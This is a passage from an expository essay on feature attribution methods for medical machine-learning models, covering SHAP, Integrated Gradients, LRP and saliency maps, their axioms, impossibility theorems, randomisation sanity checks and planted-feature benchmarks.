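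But the fall from 220 to 0.72 has two causes. Conditional shuffling removes impossible cases, and it measures only the information that a variable adds to all the others. For a model that outputs $x_1$ when its correlation with $x_2$ is $\rho$, the conditional importance of $x_1$ is $2(1-\rho^2)$. That is 2 with no correlation, 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0 for exact duplicates, although the model uses $x_1$ in the same way throughout. Retraining has the same limitation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, with squared error and the best possible model, the two methods measure the same quantity up to a factor of two. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticizes conditional shuffling because it can badly underestimate the importance of highly correlated variables.

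Grouping handles the duplicates better. If the same shuffle moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, they remain equal, no impossible case appears, and the pair has an importance of 2 in all three models. Hooker and Mentch consider the most reliable check they know of to be removing or shuffling pairs together and then retraining. However, somebody has to choose the groups, and the score doesn't show how much a model relies on each feature within a group. A doctor may not need to know that for three blood tests of the same liver function.

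### Rankings from different medical models

Real measurements are often near-duplicates. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* (Bamodu, Nezam and Chung, 2026) used 30 properties of cell nuclei from 569 breast samples. Three of them, the perimeter, area and radius of the largest nuclei, describe size. By mean absolute SHAP, these ranked first, third and seventh in one tree model (XGBoost), and second, first and fourth in a random forest. Neither ranking shows how important size is as a whole, because each divides the credit for size among three properties. Three tree models had the same top three properties, but the average smoothness of the nuclei ranked 9th, 20th and 10th.

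*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compared a wider range of models. Alalawi trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and three tree-based models to distinguish blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. The data were 615 records with age, sex and ten blood measurements. The five models had almost the same accuracy on the test patients, between 94.3 and 95.1 per cent. Rank correlations between their mean absolute SHAP scores were 0.923 to 0.958 for pairs of tree-based models, but only 0.517 to 0.699 for all other pairs. AST, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, had the highest mean absolute SHAP score in all five models.

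Alalawi attributes the differences to the design of the models. That may be largely right, but some of the gap could come from the explanation method, because the study computed SHAP exactly for the tree-based models and approximated it with KernelSHAP for the other two. The SHAP scores also came from only 50 cases, drawn from a test set with only 15 patients who had liver disease, and donors made up 88 per cent of the study's records. Between one and four of SHAP's top five variables were also in LIME's top five, but this comparison is loose because the SHAP list covered all the classes together, while each LIME list explained one typical patient.

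Other studies compare SHAP with permutation importance on the same model. *Machine learning identifies prognosticators of intracranial metastatic disease* found broad agreement on the leading variables. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the rank correlation was −0.46, but with only 12 variables this could be due to chance. Agreement between rankings offers only some reassurance, because models trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut.

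### What the model relies on and what causes the disease

In Alalawi's study, cholinesterase was the most important variable for cirrhosis in two of the three tree-based models and the second most important in the other. Liver cells make this enzyme, so its level in the blood falls as cirrhosis destroys them. It is sensible for a model to use it, but the low level is a result of the disease, and raising it would not repair the liver. The hepatitis C virus itself cannot appear in the ranking because none of the 12 variables measures it.

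Alalawi also searched for changes to the blood values that would alter a prediction. Changing one patient's prediction from "cirrhosis" to the milder "hepatitis" took a large rise in AST. This may describe the model accurately, but it would be an absurd treatment goal, since AST normally falls when a liver recovers.

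## What mathematics shows about feature attributions

No one has a set of correct feature attributions to check a method against. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a bad network, or from the effects of testing on unnatural images made by altering pixels. So they started from axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every network and every dataset. Mathematicians have since used the same approach to prove limits on what attributions can do.

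### The axioms

Let $F$ be the output being explained, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $A_i(F)$ the attribution of feature $i$.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the change in output | $\sum_i A_i(F)=F(x)-F(x')$ |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score | $x_j=x'_j$ for all $j\neq i$ and $F(x)\neq F(x')$ imply $A_i(F)\neq 0$ |
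| Implementation invariance | Networks that always give the same output get the same attributions | $F=G$ everywhere implies $A_i(F)=A_i(G)$ |
| Linearity | Attributions of a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their attributions | $A_i(aF+bG)=aA_i(F)+bA_i(G)$ |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets 0 | $\partial F/\partial x_i=0$ everywhere implies $A_i(F)=0$ |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | If swapping $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, $x_i=x_j$ and $x'_i=x'_j$, then $A_i(F)=A_j(F)$ |

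The first four best distinguish the common methods. Most of the entries below come from Sundararajan and colleagues, and the rest follow from the methods' formulas.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | No |
| DeepLIFT (ratio rule) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
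| LIME | No | Not guaranteed | Yes | Depends on the version |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact SHAP, fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation. Guided backpropagation has a further problem, which shows up in this small network:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, the output is 1, and raising $x_2$ lowers it. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, so it gives $x_2$ a score of 0 at this and every other input.

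The same network shows why DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. Move the constant 1 inside the first ReLU:

$$G(x_1,x_2)=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

$F$ and $G$ give the same output for every input. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.5 and −0.5 in $F$, but 2 and −1 in $G$. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP, like DeepLIFT, can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Basic LRP does not have this problem in a ReLU network, where it is the same as input times gradient.

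Grad-CAM, which produces many of the heatmaps used in medical imaging, fails all four, partly because it works on internal feature maps and sets negative values to zero. Its heatmaps may still be useful, but none of the guarantees in this section apply to them.

### What the uniqueness results establish

Papers often justify SHAP by saying that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy certain axioms. This is true once $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are visible, is fixed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the axioms as completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity, a weaker form of linearity. The theorem doesn't determine which $v$ to use. Filling the hidden parts of an image with black gives different Shapley values from filling them with data from other patients, and each set of values is the only one that satisfies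 the axioms for its own $v$. The choice also affects whether a feature that the model ignores gets zero credit, as the dummy axiom would suggest. It does if the hidden values come from unrelated patients, but it may not if they depend on the visible features. For example, an ignored feature can get credit because it duplicates one that the model uses.

To justify Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then argued that the straight line is the only single route that treats symmetric features equally.

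*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found a gap in the first step. The theorem behind it comes from work on cost sharing in economics, where costs never fall when someone demands more and nobody pays a negative share. A network's score, however, can fall as well as rise. Without those restrictions, routes that double back also satisfy the axioms, and they can give unreasonable attributions. Take $F=x_1x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. One route raises $x_2$ and then $x_1$, lowers them to 0 in the same order, and raises them again in that order. The attributions are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_2$ gets a negative score although raising it can never lower the output.

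Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. The methods that remain are averages over routes on which no feature reverses direction. This large family still includes Shapley values, since each order of revealing the features is one such route. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite work showing that single routes other than the one used by integrated gradients satisfy the symmetry axiom, so the second step also has a gap. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uniquely identifies integrated gradients using different sets of axioms.

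Methods in the family can divide credit differently for the same function, input and baseline. One example is a function that outputs the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

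*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a scan is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods share most of their assumptions.

The axioms also do not guarantee stability. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in a network with ReLUs, there may be no limit on how much Integrated Gradients can change relative to a small change in the image. A limit exists for networks whose gradients vary smoothly.

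### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

Completeness has a cost, which two functions of one variable are enough to show:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1 in both. But raising $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88.

Suppose somebody sees only the attribution and has to say whether a slightly larger $x$ would raise the output. The attribution is the same for $f$ and $g$, so they say yes with the same probability $p$ for both. They are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and right about $g$ with probability $1-p$, so their average accuracy over the two functions is $1/2$, the same as a coin toss.

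Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that this happens for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, if the class of models is moderately rich. Roughly, a class is rich enough if its models can vary between the baseline and the input without changing their behaviour near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. In a linear model the SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's slope and $\mu_i$ its average, so anyone who knows the average can work out the slope.

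With many features, completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, linearity ensures that SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each feature the rise in its own curve. Each curve can then bend as $g$ does without changing any attribution.

The result also applies to finding shortcuts and to working out what a person would have to change to get a different decision. An attribution of 0 doesn't guarantee that a feature is harmless. The function $4x-4x^2$ is 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so a complete method that compares $x=1$ with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ an attribution of 0. Yet at $x=1$ the output changes four times as fast as $x$. If $x$ were the brightness of a hospital's marker, the method could miss the shortcut.

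These worst-case theorems prove that any given way of reading the attributions fails for some network in the class, but not that it fails for a hospital's network. Bilodeau and colleagues also describe conditions under which the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time, but it is easy to find cases where it is wrong less often. For curves of the form $ax+bx^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the attribution and the slope at 1 have opposite signs only about 10 per cent of the time. The theorems don't provide an error rate for a deep network that reads X-rays, and I would not expect either figure to apply to one.

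The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. The gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes but can be wrong for larger ones. At $x=1$ the gradient of $g$ is −1, which suggests that lowering $x$ to 0.5 would raise the output to 1.5, but the output stays at 1.

In a related result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can reflect each model's own attributions, stay the same across equally good models and place one feature above the other in every pair. In the earlier example of two identical features, one perfect model uses only the first feature and another could use only the second, so no single ranking matches both models' attributions. Allowing ties resolves the conflict, and grouping correlated features in effect does this.

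### Class scores contain a part that the probabilities ignore

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a network's probabilities don't determine the class scores that many methods explain. Most networks with several competing classes convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function. If someone adds the same function $h(x)$ to every score, it cancels:

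$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+h(x)}}=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The gradient of each score, however, changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c+\nabla h$, and $h$ can be anything. If $h$ is 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel, every film gets the same diagnosis as before, with the same probability, but the gradient map for every class has a bright spot in that corner. A different $h$ could produce a convincing outline around the lung.

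*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries this out on VGG19, a standard image classifier. The alteration makes all the scores depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, which changes the heatmaps without changing the output probabilities. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks are different functions of the image when the score is treated as the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the same weakness when they explain scores, since by linearity they add the attributions of $h$ to the original ones.

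This matters even for networks that nobody has tampered with, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and so does little to settle what $h$ should be. It is therefore unclear why ordinary gradient maps look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores of a trained network also behave like a rough estimate of how typical an image is of each class. In their tests on CIFAR100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, training that strengthened this property made the gradients more structured and more informative, although accuracy fell from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent. Weakening the property had the opposite effect. If they are right, a gradient map for pneumonia may partly show what makes a film look like a typical pneumonia film, rather than what led the network to choose pneumonia over heart failure.

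Using the gradient of either the probability or the difference between two class scores avoids the problem, because $h$ affects neither gradient. The difference is often more useful in a clinic, because it explains one diagnosis relative to another. A network with a single yes-or-no output, such as CheXNet, doesn't have the problem, because its probability determines its score. Simonyan and colleagues' objection to explaining probabilities still applies.

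### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation's pictures are so crisp and depend so little on the class. They start with an untrained network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random weights leading to the class scores.

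Consider one small patch of the image, $y$. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters that respond positively to it. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond positively all lie on the same side as the patch, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points straight at it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $w$ is a random filter, $c$ is the spread of its weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation multiplies each filter that meets the condition by its weight to the class, with negative weights set to zero. These multipliers have the same positive average for every class, so the sum over many filters is a faint copy of the patch. Combining the overlapping patches therefore approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is being explained.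 The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which on average cancel the positive ones, leaving noise.

The proof assumes that the network has many filters and that the patches have roughly equal strength. Having enough filters is realistic when they are small, because about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours keep the error below 0.1. Without small filters, the effect mostly disappears. In a network that connected every hidden unit to the whole image, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

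When guided backpropagation is applied to a trained network, it recovers only part of the image, because the network's filters don't respond to patches without edges or other patterns they have learned to detect. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering hardly depends on the class. They made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda that caused a trained network to classify it as a "busby" (a fur hat). The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

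*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves a similar result in a different way for versions of LRP that pass back only positive relevance. At each layer, these versions multiply the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other unit below. One class starts with all its relevance on the left unit, and another starts with all of it on the right.

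| Layers passed | Class one | Class two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.5005 and 0.4995 | 0.4995 and 0.5005 |

After enough layers, the starting point affects only the overall strength of the map, not its pattern. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. Basic LRP also avoids it, as do methods that use true gradients or only run the network forward. The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, so Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues for that method. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains both kinds of method with one theory and milder assumptions.

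Medical researchers have used the affected version of LRP to show evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. Sixt and colleagues think this may do little harm, because the disease affects the whole brain and simple local features are enough to predict it. I find that only partly reassuring. Such a map can show where the network's early layers found patterns, but it would look much the same if the later layers had used them to reach the opposite diagnosis.

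### The dispute over Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and it applies even to exact Shapley values. They consider sets of features whose values, when fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of 0.

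A model with two yes-or-no findings, A and B, is enough to produce this. It gives these scores:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 1 |
| A absent | 0 | 4 |

A patient has both findings, A and B, so the score is 1. A guarantees that score whether or not B is present, but B does not guarantee any score. So A is relevant and B is irrelevant.

The SHAP calculation here assumes that all four combinations of A and B are equally common, so the average score is 1.5. Revealing A first lowers the expected score to 1, and revealing B then changes nothing. Revealing B first lowers it to 0.5, and revealing A then raises it to 1. A's changes of −0.5 and +0.5 average to a Shapley value of 0, while B's changes of 0 and −1 average to −0.5. SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference from the average score to B, even though changing B alone could not have changed this patient's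 score.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to models that predict numbers, including perfectly smooth ones.

One reply is that SHAP is correct about what it measures, which is how the expected score changes as the findings are revealed. Among all patients, those with B do have lower scores on average. Another reply is that the fault lies in the choice of game, not in Shapley's formula, and the critics themselves now take this view. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, trace the failures to the choice of $v$ and propose replacements. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) likewise treats SHAP as one choice of game among several. One alternative game sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features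 in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, A then gets 1 and B gets 0.

The critics still object to SHAP as people use it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) concludes that users should give up existing implementations where rigour matters most. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) hold that the scores can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions.

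I think the example undermines one common reading of SHAP, in which a score of 0 means that the feature didn't matter for this patient. It is less clear that the critics' notion of relevance would serve radiologists better. A region of a film guarantees a diagnosis only if the network would give that diagnosis whatever the other pixels were, even if they formed patterns that no X-ray contains. Few small regions could meet that condition in a deep network. The sets of pixels that guarantee a diagnosis might then cover most of the film, and nearly every pixel would count as relevant.

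### Different questions, and how to test one directly

Much of this disagreement comes from people asking different questions. For both $f$ and $g$, an attribution of 1 is correct as a measure of how much of the rise from the baseline is due to $x$, and is wrong only if read as describing small changes near the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

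This defence of the method is sound, but it is less help to someone reading a heatmap. A comparison with a baseline is useful if the baseline is meaningful, such as the same patient's scan from last year. A radiologist looking at a heatmap computed against a black image probably wants to know something else, such as whether the diagnosis would change if the shadow were a little fainter.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating such a task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to test it. To find out how often small changes to a shadow lower the pneumonia score, a developer can make random small changes and count how many lower it. A hundred runs will usually give the proportion to within 10 percentage points, and a thousand to within about 3. The developer still has to choose which changes to try and ensure that the altered films look like real ones.

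## Experiments that alter the model, the input or the training data

Researchers have no correct attributions to check saliency maps against, so they create situations in which they know how a map should behave. If they destroy what a network has learned, its maps should change. If they alter the input in a way that makes no difference to the network, the maps should stay the same. And if they arrange the training data so that only one feature predicts the label, the maps of an accurate network should highlight that feature.

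### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks the places in an image where the brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no network or training data, so its output cannot explain a diagnosis. The paper proposed two tests to find out which saliency methods depend on the network at all.

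The first test replaces the trained weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researchers randomise the layer that produces the class scores, then work back towards the image, computing a new map after each step until all the weights are random. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the rest as trained. They used Inception v3, a photograph classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

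Four measures were used to compare the old and new maps. Two are rank correlations, one on signed values and one on absolute values, which show whether the pixels come in the same order of importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when all the network's weights were random, which fits the proof that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Such a method can't help find a fault in a network, because a faulty network would get much the same map as a good one. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, though Grad-CAM's result was less clear than the summary suggests. Its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that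 failed, perhaps because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse and smooth.

For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several randomization steps. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 per cent of a picture's pixels are 0 and the rest are equally bright. The picture is multiplied separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers, which stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. Because the picture makes both products 0 at the same pixels, the rank correlation of their absolute values is 0.98. When the signs are kept, the rank correlation is 0.

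Gradients can also bring out edges without being multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single convolutional filter followed by ReLUs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge their states differ, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. On a chest film, the same effect would bring out the ribs and the border of the heart whether or not the network had learned anything about disease.

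The second test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled, so the network can only memorise which image has which label. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they predicted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled training labels correctly, although the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after the network was retrained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

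The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients and input times gradient maps changed mainly in the signs of their scores, and the digit remained easy to see. An analyst judging by eye could take these maps for sensible explanations of a network that had learned nothing that generalizes.

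### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of these failures come from the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the correct map for a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method were perfect.

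Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. The first used images of digits, some unchanged and some with an added rectangle or empty circle. One network learned to identify the addition and another to read the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map resembled that of a random network. In another task, each image put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The maps concentrated on the photograph that determined the label, in this example the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, so in their view the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

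These examples show that guided backpropagation can carry information about a network. But the tasks are small and artificial, and most of the evidence is maps that the reader compares by eye. The method's failure on ordinary photographs still matters to anyone who needs to explain one. Medical images may be a fairer test than digits, because a chest film contains many structures irrelevant to a given diagnosis, and a trained network should treat them differently than an untrained one would.

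Results differ again for text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied Integrated Gradients to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. The explanations became dissimilar to the originals as soon as they randomised the first layer. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers added up the attributions over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancelled, so the scores kept little of the input's own pattern.

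For photographs, Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared standard Integrated Gradients with a version that doesn't multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM was about half as high. The researchers recommend computing both versions. If a lung outline appears only in the map with the multiplication, it came from the X-ray itself.

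Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. When SSIM compares two patches $A$ and $B$, one of the factors it multiplies is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance (how far the values in the two patches rise and fall together), $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance within a patch, and $c$ is a small constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is about 0, which brings SSIM close to 0 as well. A useless method therefore gets an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which helps to explain why they do so well.

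A faithful map should also keep some of its pattern early in cascading randomisation, which starts at the top and leaves the lower layers trained at first. If those layers do not respond to a smooth lake in a photograph, the random layers above them cannot respond to it either, and the lake should stay blank in the map. Parts of the image that produce strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, random weights make the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3 per cent of the time.

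ResNets contain connections that carry a layer's input past it unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original scores, and the LRP map stayed almost the same. The map should have stayed similar, because most of the signal had bypassed the random layer.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the weights change, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest repairing the test by ignoring features that the intact layers cannot detect and leaving out whatever flows through the bypasses. They admit that such repairs are hard to define formally or have to be tailored to each network design, so the test would lose its simplicity.

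Researchers still use randomisation tests as pass-or-fail checks. In its reporting checklist, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends giving the result of at least one such test, and advises against drawing strong conclusions about a model's reasoning from a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used layer-by-layer randomisation as a check, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which includes X-rays of collapsed lungs, still does.

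*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a short version of the test on 200 chest X-rays, with one convolutional network and one vision transformer. It randomises the final classification layer, then also the last block of layers, and measures the rank correlation between the maps. Most of each network stays intact, so even a faithful map could keep much of its pattern. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that a moderate correlation in this version should not count against a method.

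### Changes to the input that should not matter

A saliency map should not depend on which numbers a computer uses for black and white. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with two networks that read handwritten digits. The first takes black as 0 and white as 1. The second takes the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is −1 and white is 0. To compensate, the researchers changed only the constants $b$ in the first layer. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ the weights of a unit, then

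$$b_2=b_1-w^{T}m \quad\text{gives}\quad w^{T}(x+m)+b_2=w^{T}x+b_1$$

Every later value and every gradient is the same in the two networks. Both had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent and made the same prediction for each digit.

| Method | Effect of the shift on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None |
| Guided backpropagation | None |
| Input times gradient | Changes |
| LRP | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of 0 | Changes |
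| Integrated Gradients, darkest value as baseline | None |

Suppose the gradient at every pixel is 2. In the first network, input times gradient gives 2 to a white pixel and 0 to a black one. In the second, it gives 0 to the white pixel and −2 to the black one. All the importance has moved from the pen stroke to the background, although the prediction is the same. SmoothGrad does not prevent this, because it behaves like whichever method it averages.

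Integrated Gradients fails here because a baseline of 0 is a black image to the first network and a white one to the second, so the two maps show importance relative to different images. Choosing a black baseline for both networks makes the maps agree, but only when the shift is the same for every pixel. The same problem could easily arise with CT scans. The standard scale gives water the value 0 and air −1000, but many programs rescale the values to start at 0, so a baseline of 0 would mean water in one program and air in another. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data consistently, but warn that this does not guarantee reliable maps under other transformations.

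Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured the effect of small noise. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.02 and recorded how much the Integrated Gradients maps changed. The average score over ten photographs was 0.29. On the usual definition, which divides the change by the size of the original map, this is a 29 per cent change. That is large for such a small disturbance, though some of it may be faithful to the model, since gradients can vary sharply between nearly identical images.

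The same measurements show that stability is weak evidence that a map reflects what the network has learned. As Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised the network, the stability score stayed between 0.29 and 0.45. The fully randomised network's maps were almost as stable as the trained network's.

People can also steer explanations deliberately, as studies cited in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* have shown.

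### Planting the right answer

Randomisation tests can expose a method that ignores the network, but they can't show that a method finds the feature the network uses. To test that, researchers have to know which feature it is. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early dataset for this purpose and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that matter little to the network.

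A network may ignore a conspicuous feature added to its images. If every film that shows cancer carries a watermark, for example, the network might still rely on the tumours. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) address this by first altering the labels. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a network that uses only the original content can be right at most $\max(r,1-r)$ of the time. With $r=0.5$, that is no better than chance. They then add the watermark according to the new labels. If a network reaches 95 per cent accuracy, it must be getting nearly all of that accuracy from the watermark.

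A faithful map of such a network should put almost all its heat where the watermark is or would have been. The second part matters because a missing watermark is evidence too. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of heat in this region $R$,

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. They trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds, with a watermark, blur, pixel noise or a change of brightness or hue as the planted feature. Seventy of the networks passed 95 per cent accuracy.

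None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would put 40 per cent there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For LIME, this is because it can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one. A map may therefore explain a positive diagnosis reasonably well but mislead users about a negative one. SHAP also highlighted clear watermarks more strongly than faint ones, although users most need help with the faint ones. Visibility had no consistent effect for the other methods and alterations.

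Zhou and colleagues tried the same design on text. They changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network was right more than 97 per cent of the time, yet the articles received only 8.6 per cent of the total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

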